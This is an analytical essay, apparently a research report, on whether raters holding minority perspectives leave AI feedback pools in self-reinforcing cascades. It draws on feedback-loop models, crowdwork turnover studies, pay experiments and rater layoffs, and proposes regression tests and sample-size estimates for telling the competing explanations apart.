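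Newcomers may be at extra risk of removal. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, the very low scores in one large dataset belonged mostly to people who had labeled too few samples for a stable estimate. If a minority has high turnover, more of its members are new at any given time, so more of them will get a bad score by chance.

### Changing one's answers instead of leaving

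Some raters change their answers rather than lose the work. Munir and colleagues describe "performative alignment" among data workers in the Global South, who suppress their own judgment and guess what the client wants because they might not be paid otherwise.

Other projects require raters to agree. For the Chinese preference data in *Cheems* (2025), a team of 29 professional raters worked on prompts in pairs, and the two had to reach 90% agreement. When they differed, they discussed the item until they reached a consensus based on the guidelines rather than on personal judgment. In the example above, a minority rater agrees with a majority colleague on 60% of items, so the pair would always fall short. With random pairing, a minority rater would face these discussions on 70% of assignments when the minority share is 30%, and on 90% when it is 10%. This growing burden could lead the remaining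 minority raters to resign or give in.

Conforming to the majority affects a rater's like-minded colleagues much as leaving does. In a pool of 30 minority and 70 majority raters, suppose ten of the minority start to answer as the majority would. The other 20 now match only each other on the disputed items, and their expected agreement drops from 0.72 to 0.68. If those ten had left instead, it would have dropped to 0.69. Conformity therefore lowers the remaining minority's scores slightly more than departure does, and it can spread in the same way. A company that tracked only resignations would miss this, because all 100 raters would still be at work.

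### Retraining as a second loop

The loop that runs through the model has a more developed theory. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this loop among users of a product such as a speech recognizer. Developers usually train such a system to minimize its average error, or loss. A small group contributes little to the average, so the system can work badly for that group and still have a low average error. Some of the group's members then stop using the product and supplying data, and the next version works even worse for the group.

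In the model, a retention function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their expected loss R rises. Each round, the number of users in a group, N, changes according to

next N = N × ν(R) + b,

where b is the number of new users. The developers then retrain the model on the new mix of users, which changes everybody's loss, and the next round begins.

Two equal groups with equal losses can be in balance, so that the update leaves their sizes unchanged. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a condition under which even a tiny imbalance will grow. This happens when the amount by which a small shift in the mix of users can raise one group's loss exceeds the system's ability to absorb such shifts. For k equal groups, that ability is (1 − ν) divided by −ν′/k, where ν′ is the slope of the retention function.

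In their simplest example, a model outputs one number. One group wants −1, the other wants +1, and the loss is the squared distance from what the user wanted. With equal groups, the best output is 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. If retention is exp(−R), the two sides of the condition are 4 and about 3.4, so the balance is unstable.

Suppose 51% of users want +1 at the start of a round. The best output on average is now 0.02. The larger group's loss falls to 0.96 and the smaller group's rises to 1.04, so 38.3% of the larger group stay, compared with 35.3% of the smaller one. Equal numbers of new users then join each group, which partly restores the balance.

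Users may react more or less strongly to a bad experience, which we can represent by writing retention as exp(−sR), with a larger s for a stronger reaction. Each round then multiplies a small imbalance by

(1 + 2s) × e^(−s).

The first factor reflects how the imbalance grows among retained users, because the larger group starts ahead and keeps more of its members. The second factor is the fraction of users who stay, and it shrinks the imbalance because newcomers from both groups replace those who leave in equal numbers. At s = 1 the product is about 1.10, so the imbalance doubles about every seven rounds.

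Once s exceeds about 1.26, the multiplier drops below 1 and the balance is stable. More than 71% of users then leave in every round, and so many of those present are new that the mix of users depends largely on the mix of arrivals. This is why a cascade doesn't become more likely in this range, even though people react more strongly.

### Who replaces the people who leave

That result depends on equal arrivals. If new users have the same mix as those who remain, as they might when people join through friends, newcomers no longer correct the imbalance. The second factor disappears and the multiplier becomes 1 + 2s, which is above 1 however weak the reaction.

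| Strength of reaction, s | Users who stay each round at balance | Multiplier with equal arrivals | Multiplier if recruits mirror those who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.21 | 2 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.10 | 3 |
| 1.26 | 28% | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.68 | 5 |

At s = 1, a group that starts with 51% of users has 53% after one round, 59% after two, 75% after three and 95% after four. The recruitment rule can therefore determine whether a small imbalance fades, grows slowly or leaves one group with nearly all the users within a few rounds.

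*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives a similar example with 1,000 users of an online platform, 495 in one group and 505 in the other. Each round, the platform recommends something to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second. Everyone else leaves, and new users replace them in proportion to each group's current share of the platform. The first group gradually shrinks to a small fraction of the users.

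This isn't a cascade in the sense used here, because each group's exit rate stays constant. When recruitment copies the current mix, a constant gap of 10 percentage points is enough to keep shrinking the first group's share. If each group always supplied half of the replacements, the same gap would leave the first group with about 45% of users. A company that recruits through referrals could easily mistake their effect on the mix for a cascade.

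Recruitment can also have a tipping point. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) models people who are encouraged to apply when they see others like themselves already selected. Under one of the selection policies it examines, a minority that starts small enough eventually disappears from the applicant pool. Under another, the minority makes up a larger share of those selected than of those who applied, and its share of applicants grows towards the target.

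Steady hiring from outside, on the other hand, puts a floor under the minority. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied two groups with constant arrivals. They proved that under fairly general conditions, once one group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling. The key condition is that a group's retention goes up when its share does, while the other group's goes down. But in the main case they analyze, the shares settle at a ratio of

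(minority arrivals / majority arrivals) × (majority exit rate / minority exit rate).

If 20% of newly hired raters hold the minority perspective, and 8% of minority raters and 4% of the others leave each month, the minority share settles at 11%. If losses raise the minority's exit rate to 16%, the share settles at 6%, which is much smaller but not zero. Most of the remaining minority raters would be recent hires, though, and they might leave before they had labeled much.

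### How strong the evidence on retraining is

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their idea on a system that suggests the next word as people type. They trained versions of it on 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African-American English from 10% to 90%, with the rest in Standard American English. They then asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the system's help. The workers then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using such a system.

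The researchers used these answers to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on the mix of tweets, then simulated many rounds. With ordinary training, the median retention for the minority dialect was 0.7.

After people retyped ten tweets, the experiment measured retention by asking whether they would keep using the product. It did not track actual use. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so a worker in the African-American English group did not necessarily speak it. The experiment supports the claim that people like a system less when it was trained on less of the language they are typing, but the cascade itself happened only in the simulation.

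Zhang and colleagues provide even less evidence about behavior. They tested their results on artificial data and a well-known income dataset. Neither records anyone leaving, so they assumed a rule for departures. These papers show that a cascade follows from certain assumptions about how people react, but not how often those assumptions hold.

The speed is also uncertain. In another simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups start with the same size, arrivals and good service. In most runs, the losing group keeps good service for about 300 rounds and then loses it quickly. If a round were a six-week labeling contract, 300 rounds would take about 35 years. Unequal starting sizes or recruitment through referrals could make the loss much faster.

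Other theoretical work suggests that many retraining loops are stable. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) notes that retraining settles when the model has little influence on the data it later learns from. Hardt also argues that part of what a model predicts, such as the real quality of an item, doesn't depend on the model. This makes a runaway process less likely, though a system can still settle at a point that serves one group badly.

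*Stay or Stray* (2026) models a recommender system with two groups of users. Both groups stay if their tastes remain different enough for the system to tell them apart and serve each one. This can't happen in Hashimoto and colleagues' example, because everybody gets the same number. A chatbot that adapts to the person using it falls between these two cases. It may give a religious user and a secular user different advice about grief, and then neither has to get worse advice when the other's group grows.

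### Training for the worst-off group

Hashimoto and colleagues also propose a remedy, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), one of several training methods that protect minorities. DRO minimizes the worst average loss over a range of reweighted versions of the data, rather than the average loss on the original data. In practice, training ignores examples whose loss is below some threshold and gives extra weight to those far above it. If the model serves a minority badly, many of the high-loss examples will come from that group, so the model improves for them.

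Developers can use DRO without knowing who belongs to the minority, as long as they assume a minimum size for the groups they want to protect. The smaller that size, the wider the range of reweightings DRO must consider. In the autocomplete simulation, DRO raised the minority's median retention from 0.7 to 0.85 and its satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, with slightly worse results for the majority. In the simulation where the losing group's service collapsed after about 300 rounds, DRO kept accuracy for that group at around 80%.

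DRO can amplify spammers as well as dissenters, because random or malicious labels also produce high losses. An agreement filter has the opposite weakness, since it can mistake dissenters for spammers and remove them. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown minorities and resist bad data. This is a serious limitation for rater pools, because 15–19% of the people in the two datasets that Fleisig and colleagues used were spammers.

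Zhang and colleagues add that a remedy has to equalize whatever makes people leave. In their simulations, one group dwindled when both groups had the same decision threshold, the same false positive rate or the same approval rate. Equalizing the groups' losses kept each group at its share of arrivals, because the simulated users left in response to loss. If raters leave because of low agreement scores, a model that works better for them won't keep them.

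### Do paid raters leave like users?

People stop using a speech recognizer when it keeps mishearing them. Paid raters don't need the model to work well, and poor answers may even give them more work. Some may be put off by reading answers that offend them all day, but their work depends much less on the model's quality than a user's choice to keep using a product does. The retraining loop alone therefore seems a poor description of paid raters.

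It fits people who give feedback voluntarily far better. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on reactions from users of Meta's AI chatbot, who could mark a response with a "Love" reaction. A response without one counts as a negative example, so dissatisfied users influence the model only while they keep using the chatbot. *Users as Annotators* (2025) also proposes collecting preference labels from ordinary users, with quality control. A company that does this could expose the same people to both loops, since they might leave because the model suits them badly or lose their influence because their labels look unreliable.

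Retraining could push out paid minority raters if the company checks their work against a model trained on the pool's majority labels. In the earlier example, that model gives the majority's answer on every disputed item, so a minority rater agrees with it 60% of the time, and having more like-minded colleagues no longer raises that rate. With a cut-off of 70%, minority raters fail the first review even if they make up 45% of the pool.

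Mixing AI labels in with human ones has a milder effect. If a company adds 20 AI raters that follow the majority to a pool of 30 minority and 70 majority raters, the minority share falls to 25% and its expected agreement falls to 0.70, right at the cut-off, even though no one has left. Companies are likely to end up with AI raters that follow the majority if they choose them by how well they agree with people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test for whether an AI model can stand in for human raters. In its simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

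## The view that raters leave one by one, for pay, workload and lack of tasks

Raters also quit because the pay is low, the work is dull or there is nothing to do. If these reasons explain most departures, one rater's exit has little effect on when another leaves, even if the two judge outputs the same way. Minority raters could still leave faster than the majority, perhaps because they can find better-paid work, and their share could fall a long way. But, as in the earlier example of constant exit rates, that fall would not make the remaining minority raters leave any sooner.

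### Turnover on Mechanical Turk

Some of the most detailed data on turnover come from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018), Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis posted a 30-second survey there every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. It paid five cents, and each worker could answer it once every 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people.

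To estimate how quickly workers left, the researchers used capture-recapture, a method from ecology. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many of a new catch carry the mark. Here, answering the survey counted as being caught. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered, and 593 of them answered again in June. The researchers compared many pairs of months and found less overlap between months that were further apart. From the speed of that decline, they estimated that half of the workers leave within 404 days, a half-life they describe more loosely as 12 to 18 months. New arrivals balanced the departures, so the total stayed fairly steady.

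A half-life of 404 days means an exit rate of about 5% a month. The model assumes that everyone has the same constant exit rate, which rules out a cascade. But when the researchers let the rate vary over time, they found no significant variation, which is reasonable evidence against a platform-wide exodus in those years. It is little evidence about small groups, whose exits barely affect the overall rate. If 1% of workers held some minority perspective and their monthly exit rate rose from 5% to 20%, the platform's rate would rise only to 5.15%.

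Difallah and colleagues also tested whether demographic traits predicted how often people took part. The odds were 1.46 times as high for Indian workers, and there was no significant link with gender, household income or household size. This is only indirect evidence about length of stay, because the researchers counted how many times each person answered over the 28 months. Someone who answered monthly and soon left could have the same count as someone who stayed throughout and rarely answered. A gender gap in length of stay would probably still have shown up in the count, unless the group that left sooner also answered more often before leaving.

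The mix of workers can also change while the total stays steady. Around May 2016 the US share of workers dropped sharply, while the shares from Canada, Britain and other countries jumped. The researchers think this was because Amazon reversed a policy that had restricted sign-ups from abroad. The international share then drifted back towards its earlier level, perhaps because many newcomers soon left.

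The same thing can happen to a minority perspective. Suppose the earlier pool of 100 raters has the same constant exit rates, but everyone who leaves is replaced, and 20% of the recruits hold the minority perspective. The minority share still falls to 15% after one year and 13% after two. A manager who tracked only headcount and turnover would miss this decline, because the pool stays at 100 members and its overall exit rate falls slightly, from 4.8% to 4.5%, as it comes to contain fewer of the people who leave quickly.

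### Pay, waiting and strict standards

Experiments confirm that pay affects whether people stay. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, recruited 225 people on Prolific, a site where researchers hire study participants. They randomly advertised either $7.25 or $14.50 an hour for a two-part study that took about half an hour. Among people given minimal instructions, 44% of the lower-paid group dropped out, compared with 24% of the higher-paid group.

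Some participants also got extra instructions, which described the tasks, explained that dropouts harm the research and required people to type a promise to finish. The instructions had no significant effect. Dropout was 36% at the lower pay rate and 23% at the higher one.

Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) studied 359 Mechanical Turk workers in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* and also found that pay significantly predicted attrition. Ritchey and colleagues report that dropout in that study ranged from 30% in the highest-paid group to 82% in the lowest-paid.

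A lack of tasks works much like a pay cut for raters. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who earns the median $15 an hour for the median 29 paid hours, and waits another eight hours unpaid, earns less than $12 an hour overall.

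Workload was a common complaint too. About 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and more than half of those who worked under a time estimate felt it was often too short. These are plausible reasons to quit, though a survey of current workers can't show how many people left because of them.

Strict standards can also drive people out one by one. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) hired 1,134 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether short descriptions matched parts of images. They mixed in questions with obvious answers and generally rejected work from anyone whose accuracy on the last 30 of these fell below a threshold, which was 96% for some workers and 70% for others.

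Of the 267 workers who had the 96% threshold and could see their own score, 200 stopped once they fell below it. Almost everyone who could see a 70% threshold continued. The stricter threshold did not make workers significantly more accurate. The correct answers were fixed in advance, so this standard could not start a cascade, as an agreement score could.

### Most people who leave do so early

In many online studies, most of the people who drop out do so near the beginning. Toxtli, Curtis and Savage (2024), in *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers*, recruited 126 people on the crowdwork site Toloka for a two-week field experiment. Of these, 71 dropped out, all in the first week and usually within the first day. In Ritchey and colleagues' experiment, 65 of the 73 dropouts left during the first part. *Methodological considerations for behavioral studies relying on response time outcomes*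 reports that losses can exceed 75% within a week, mostly between the screening and the first session.

Studies that follow people for longer vary widely. All but the last row of this table come from earlier research that Ritchey and colleagues summarize.

| Platform | Time since the start | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, inexperienced participants | 2 weeks | about 25% |
| Prolific, another study | 1 year | 25% |
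| The same Prolific study | 19 months | about 40% |
| Mechanical Turk | several weeks to months | 30% |
| Mechanical Turk | up to 1 year | 55% |
| Toloka, Toxtli and colleagues | 2 weeks | 56% |

These figures measure whether people came back to a particular study. Some of those who didn't may have kept working elsewhere on the same platform.

When losses are heaviest early on, the exit rate falls over time, whereas in a cascade it would rise. We would expect a falling rate if people simply differ in how much the work suits them. Suppose that of 20 minority raters, ten each have a 14% chance of leaving every month and ten have a 2% chance. The group's exit rate starts at 8%. After a year, nine or ten raters remain, mostly from the second ten, and the rate has fallen to about 4%, although nobody's chance of leaving has changed.

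The exit rate can also rise without a cascade. In the 19-month Prolific study, losses imply a monthly exit rate of about 2.4% in the first year, when 25% of participants left, and about 3.1% afterward. The participants may have tired of the study or gradually stopped using the site, and there is no particular reason to think they were reacting to one another.

### When the work stops for everyone

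Many raters leave because their project ends. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news feature from 凤凰网, follows a writer it calls Katya. She joined a project at the data platform Mercor, where several hundred people were writing chatbot prompts and standards for judging the answers. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor said it was canceled.

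A cancellation of this kind removes minority and majority raters at once, without any of them influencing the others. Its effect on the wider pool depends on who worked on the project. If most of a vendor's Vietnamese speakers were on it, a perspective common among them could disappear from the vendor's data in a day.

Hiring for the next project can also change the mix of raters. Mercor soon offered Katya other work, which she took. The onboarding call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, at 6:30 on a Sunday evening. People with small children or a second job would have found that schedule harder, so a company that hires this way may end up with a different group even if it invites everyone from the canceled project.

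Short projects also leave less time for a cascade driven by isolation. Under the rule invented for the earlier cascade example, a six-week contract would lose less than a tenth of a rater more than if exit rates stayed constant. Short projects offer less protection against the faster cascade that agreement reviews can cause.

Whole platforms can also close. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* carried a notice that the site would stop accepting new customers on July 30, 2026. In August, Amazon announced that it would shut the site permanently on September 30. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reports that many workers had already moved to competing platforms. The turnover figures from 2015 to 2017 come from Mechanical Turk, and nobody seems to have published a comparable half-life for Mercor or other current vendors.

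Companies also remove people individually. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can include more than ten thousand people. One contractor called using AI "the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP." Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done this. Such dismissals may remove little perspective from the feedback, because a rater who submits a chatbot's answer isn't supplying their own judgment. But reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, and they may wrongly suspect some people who write or work that way.

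Other workers never learn why they lost access. Computer Weekly reports that Turkopticon, an advocacy group for Mechanical Turk workers, identified hundreds of account suspensions. One 68-year-old man could not buy food or pay rent while his account was suspended. A suspension like his might look the same as a resignation in a vendor's records.

### Strong selection without a cascade

People who leave for their own reasons can still differ greatly from those who stay. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, observed attrition of 30% to 50% in online experiments and showed how badly it can distort results. In one experiment, imagining putting on eyeliner seemed to make people lose weight. In another, recalling a few happy events seemed to take more effort than recalling many.

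The eyeliner result probably arose because more men than women quit the task. Suppose 50 men who weigh 85 kg on average and 50 women who weigh 70 kg on average start it, and half of the men quit. The group's average weight falls from 77.5 kg to 75 kg, although no one has lost weight. Each man can decide to quit on his own, without any contact with other participants.

Rating tasks could sort people in the same way. Someone might spend months comparing answers about cooking but quit after a day of reading slurs against their own ethnic group. If other members of that group quit for the same reason, the project loses many of the people who would have judged the slurs most severely, even if none of them knows that the others have left.

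Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023), in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, distinguish people who would drop out of any version of a study from people who would drop out of only one. If only the first group leaves, the comparison between versions is still fair for those who remain, though they may no longer represent the people the researchers set out to study. Losing the second group can make the comparison misleading. Similarly, a company could lose a perspective on one kind of rating task and keep it on another, depending on how it assigns the work.

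Hata and colleagues found signs of strong selection in a large image-labeling project that recruited only US workers. Of the 305 survey respondents who had done at least 100 tasks, 73% were women. Difallah and colleagues put women at 55% of US workers on the platform at around the same time. If the project started with that mix, women were more than twice as likely as men to become long-term workers. Women may also have been more willing to answer the survey, which reached 815 people. The selection matters for the data because the busiest fifth of workers did about 90% of the tasks.

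Toxtli and colleagues found that dropout on Toloka was not significantly related to region (p = 0.53) or gender (p = 0.94), and they suggest that this helps to rule out demographic bias in who stayed. But the test covered only 77 people, too few to do that. If it included all 55 who stayed, it included only 22 of the 71 who left, and with groups of that size it would miss a real difference of 25 percentage points about half the time. The reported statistics also suggest that the regional comparison split people among 35 countries, or about two per country.

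Researchers often lack the information to check who left. Ritchey and colleagues asked about demographics at the end of their study, after about a third of the participants had left. Lo and colleagues found that 60% of the 131 articles they examined in a journal of experimental political science did not mention attrition. None of these studies recorded whether the people who left would have judged AI outputs differently.

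Low pay alone could also make raters with a particular perspective leave faster, for example if that perspective happened to be more common among the lower-paid agency workers at Google's contractor GlobalLogic. In *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) surveyed crowdworkers about studies that run over several sessions and concluded that workers' availability depends partly on where they come from. Soprano recommends partial payments and warns that workers fear having their performance measured.

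### Departures that may still be connected

The pay experiments show that pay matters, but they can't rule out that colleagues' departures matter too, because neither experiment varied whether participants knew that others had left. Low pay could also make people more responsive to each other's departures, since someone who is already unhappy may leave after just a tip from a friend about a better platform.

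Crowdwork is solitary, but many crowdworkers are in contact with one another. More than half of the people who completed Toxtli and colleagues' experiment said they used web forums for help with their work. Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk Is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* reports that news of the closure spread through online groups, and most workers heard it there before Amazon's email arrived. Katya's first Mercor project had a Slack channel with hundreds of people. Contacts like these could spread departures within a minority whose members mostly talk to each other.

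A shortage of tasks could itself cause a cascade. For example, a vendor might need three separate ratings for every answer in Vietnamese and have four raters who can supply them. The work can continue after one rater leaves. If a second leaves, the vendor can no longer complete any item and may pause the project, which leaves the last two raters with nothing to do. If they then leave too, each might accurately tell an interviewer that they left for lack of work, even though the work ran out because two colleagues had left.

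## What evidence would separate the three explanations

If minority raters leave because others like them have left, they must find out about those departures. Filtering by agreement score doesn't require such knowledge, since a rater's score can fall without any contact with colleagues. The social explanation therefore depends on whether people who rate from home know who else is still working.

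### What remote raters know about each other

For *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) interviewed 118 crowdworkers in India, many of whom were in close contact with other workers. To signal that good work had appeared, some would phone a friend and hang up before the call connected, which was free. Workers also traded theories about why platforms suspend accounts. The researchers found some interviewees through referrals and worker forums, so the group was probably more sociable than usual. But they also posted a short task on Mechanical Turk in 2014 and asked people how they had found it. Of 4,856 workers, 41% came from an online forum and 36% from searching the site.

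Many workers read forums without knowing anyone there. In *Lessons Learned from an Experiment in Crowdsourcing Complex Citizen Engineering Tasks*, Staffelbach, Sempolinski and colleagues (2014) asked 59 Mechanical Turk workers which worker networks they had ever used. Only 13.5% had used none, and 60% regularly used one particular forum. In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) tried to map contacts between workers by asking 10,354 of them to pick a nickname, swap nicknames with other workers they knew and record the link. About 59% used a forum, but only 13.4% had a link to anyone, and those workers had a median of two links.

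Some people probably had contacts but didn't swap nicknames with them. Still, at that rate, fewer than three of the 20 minority raters in the earlier pool of 100 would have a recorded contact anywhere on the platform, let alone one who shared their perspective.

Yin and colleagues found that links between workers mostly joined people from the same country, with similar experience or with a taste for the same tasks. On average, 78% of an Indian worker's links were to other Indians, who made up 13% of connected workers. They found no consistent clustering by age, gender or education. If departures spread through contacts, a minority perspective common in one country would be more at risk than one common among women or older people.

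Connected workers were more likely than others to have been on the platform for over a year (55% compared with 46%). Friends may help people stay, or people may make more friends the longer they stay.

Forum readers may not notice when someone leaves if few people post repeatedly. *Voices of Workers* (Du and Lease, 2023) studied 26 discussions about journalists and media coverage on a Mechanical Turk forum with over 80,000 members. Only five accounts appeared in more than one of those discussions.

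Company chat channels make departures much easier to see. When xAI laid off at least 500 of the people who train its chatbot Grok in September 2025, the membership count on the company's Slack fell from over 1,500 to about 1,000 in a day and to around 900 four days later. "We were all kind of sitting there watching the numbers go down," one of their colleagues told a reporter for Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*. xAI closed many of its public channels shortly after the layoffs began.

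GlobalLogic, the contractor that employs raters for Google, had long encouraged its remote staff to meet online. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that union members used the company's social channels in January 2025 to send 1,800 coworkers a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company banned staff from using the channels during working hours. A union complaint covered by Fortune (2025) alleges that GlobalLogic barred workers from discussing wages in the channels while allowing other non-work topics. Some raters moved to a private chat for union members.

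Raters who are in contact with each other don't necessarily quit when a colleague leaves. After GlobalLogic fired one of the organizers, union membership tripled. Losing a colleague may have led some raters to organize instead of leaving, though Fraizer gives no figures for how many stayed.

Raters at these two companies clearly knew that colleagues were leaving, but none of these studies examined whether they knew that those colleagues judged outputs the same way they did.

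### What each explanation predicts

The explanations disagree about who leaves next and about which changes would stop the losses.

| | People leave because similar colleagues left | Agreement filters push people out | People leave for their own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leaves soon after a minority rater does | Minority raters who knew that person or noticed the loss | Minority raters scored against the same pool, even if they know nobody | Nobody in particular |
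| Agreement score before leaving | No particular change | Falls | No particular change |
| Effect of hiding departures from raters | Fewer later exits | None | None |
| Effect of scoring against fixed reference answers | None | Later exits no longer depend on earlier ones | None |
| Effect of earlier departures when pay and task supply stay the same | Continues | Continues, but only through the score | None |

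A falling score doesn't necessarily indicate filtering, because a rater who has already decided to quit may become careless. To tell these cases apart, a vendor could rescore the rater's answers from months ago, using only the colleagues who remain. The old answers would also score lower if the score fell because like-minded colleagues had left, but not if it fell because the rater had become careless.

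Researchers also need to identify minority raters using different items from those they use for scoring. Otherwise they would choose people for disagreeing and then find that those people have low agreement scores.

### Why clustered exits prove little

Suppose that in three months out of four, each of 20 minority raters has a 5% chance of leaving. In the fourth month, a rival platform tries to recruit them and the chance rises to 17%. The average monthly chance is 8%, as in the earlier example, but we would expect one departure in an ordinary month and three or four in the recruitment month. The vendor's records would show clusters of departures even though no rater left because another did.

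Workers arrived in bunches at the mapping task that Gray and colleagues posted. On days when more than 100 people did the task, 55% came from forums, compared with 22% on quieter days, and most of the big spikes matched a forum post. A post about better pay elsewhere could similarly lead many raters to leave a project at once. Those exits would be part of a cascade if a former rater wrote the post after moving to the new job, because an earlier departure would have led to them, but not if the new employer's recruiter wrote it. The exit dates would look the same in either case.

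Data on who knows whom would help, but vendors may have only rough substitutes. *An Empirical Investigation of Worker Clusters in TopCoder* (Saremi, Shamszare and colleagues, 2022) linked workers on a software contest site if they had registered for the same tasks. A vendor could build a similar network for raters from its assignment records. But people who do the same tasks also run out of work at the same time, so exits would cluster in this network even if none of the raters had ever spoken.

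### A test using exit rates

A better test follows each rater month by month and estimates the chance that the person leaves in the next month. A standard model for this is a logistic regression,

log-odds of leaving = a + b × minority share + c × agreement score + d × pay + e × task volume,

where every predictor comes from the month before. Researchers would fit it to minority raters first. Under the social explanation, b is negative, meaning that a lower share goes with more exits, and it stays negative when the model includes the agreement score. Under filtering, b is negative if the model leaves out the score and shrinks towards zero once it is included. If people leave for their own reasons, b should be close to zero either way.

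The study needs many pools, since within a single pool the minority share is the same for everyone in a given month and usually drifts downward along with many other things, such as enthusiasm for the project. Majority raters in the same pools are a useful comparison, because a pay cut or a dull batch of work would probably affect them too.

Controlling for task volume can hide a real cascade. One departure can make a vendor pause the work, as in the earlier case of the Vietnamese raters, and a model that holds task volume fixed would remove that effect. Researchers should fit the model with and without task volume. They should also account for how long each rater has been in the pool, because the early loss of people who were always likely to quit may cancel out a rise in the quit rate caused by colleagues' departures.

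Even with these controls, something unrecorded, like the recruitment drive above, could affect only the minority raters. The best protection is an outside shock that removes some minority raters and leaves conditions unchanged for the rest, as unexpected deaths did in Fietz and Schmeißer's Brazilian study. For raters, the shock might be a staffing agency losing its contract. Researchers would compare the remaining minority raters with minority raters in pools that lost the same number of majority raters.

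The xAI layoffs show how hard it is to find a shock that isn't mixed with other changes. Many of the people cut in the second wave appeared to be on international contracts through outside agencies, so the company may well have lost perspectives that were common in particular countries. But in the same few days it announced a 10% raise, made workers take tests that would determine their roles, and moved its remaining generalists into specialties. Some of these changes would encourage people to stay, while others would drive them away. GlobalLogic's ban on social channels changed how much contact raters had with each other, which could in principle test the social explanation, but the company also laid off hundreds of people in early 2025.

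A vendor could avoid these problems with an experiment that doesn't require dismissing anyone. It could hide the membership lists of randomly chosen pools, or score a random half of its raters against fixed reference answers and the rest against their colleagues. Hiding the lists should reduce later exits only if the social explanation is right, and using reference answers should reduce them only if the filtering explanation is right.

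### How many raters a study would need

In the earlier example, 7.4 of the 20 minority raters remain after a year with a constant exit rate, and 5.2 remain under the cascade. Data from one pool can't distinguish the two, because even with a constant rate, chance alone would leave five or fewer minority raters about one time in five.

The table shows how many minority raters a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a cascade after 12 months, at the usual 5% significance level. It compares pools with a constant exit rate to pools in which raters react to losses, using the same reaction strengths as earlier.

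| Reaction to a falling share | Minority left out of 20 | Minority raters needed in each group | Pools of 100 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rule | 5.2 | about 290 | 15 |
| As for Black women in the US firm | 6.5 | about 2,000 | about 100 |
| As in the Brazilian study | 7.3 | over 200,000 | over 10,000 |

The first row already requires 3,000 raters in total. The last row is infeasible, since AWU-CWA and TechEquity estimate the whole workforce behind foundation models at tens of thousands. A cascade as weak as the Brazilian one could exist in every rater pool without any study of this design detecting it, though it would also do little damage.

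These figures are based on the assumption that raters leave independently, which is false in a cascade. If ρ is the correlation between the exits of two minority raters in the same pool, a study needs roughly 1 + 19ρ times as many people, so a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the required sample size.

When the reaction is strong, following the pools for longer greatly reduces the number of raters needed. Under the invented rule, about 45 minority raters in each group would be enough after 18 months, because the cascade would have removed nearly everyone by then. But few projects may last that long, given Lambert's typical contract of six weeks.

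A sudden loss also makes the effect easier to see. If an outside event removed ten of a pool's 20 minority raters at once, their share would drop to 11%. Under the invented rule, 41% of the remaining ten would leave within three months, compared with 23% of minority raters in pools that lost nobody. About 100 minority raters in each group, from ten affected pools and five unaffected ones, would be enough to detect that difference, before any adjustment for correlated exits.

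### Whether anyone has the data

Published research rarely includes the information needed for the test. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at major language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. They checked that an AI model agreed with a hand-made reference set about as well as people agreed with each other, then used it to extract the details.

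| Detail | Share of tasks that reported it |
|---|---|
| How the project recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotator training | 18.7% |

Papers also often left out pay, demographic traits, how the researchers resolved disagreements, and the agreement values. No paper reported annotators' political orientation for any of the 72 tasks in the hand-made set. Reporting improved until about 2022 and then leveled off. It was worse when annotators evaluated a model's outputs, which is closer to what raters do, than when they built a dataset.

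The researchers found the papers by searching for words such as "annotator" and "human evaluation", so the true reporting rates across the field may be lower. Someone may also have recorded details that a paper leaves out, and the audit provides little evidence about commercial vendors.

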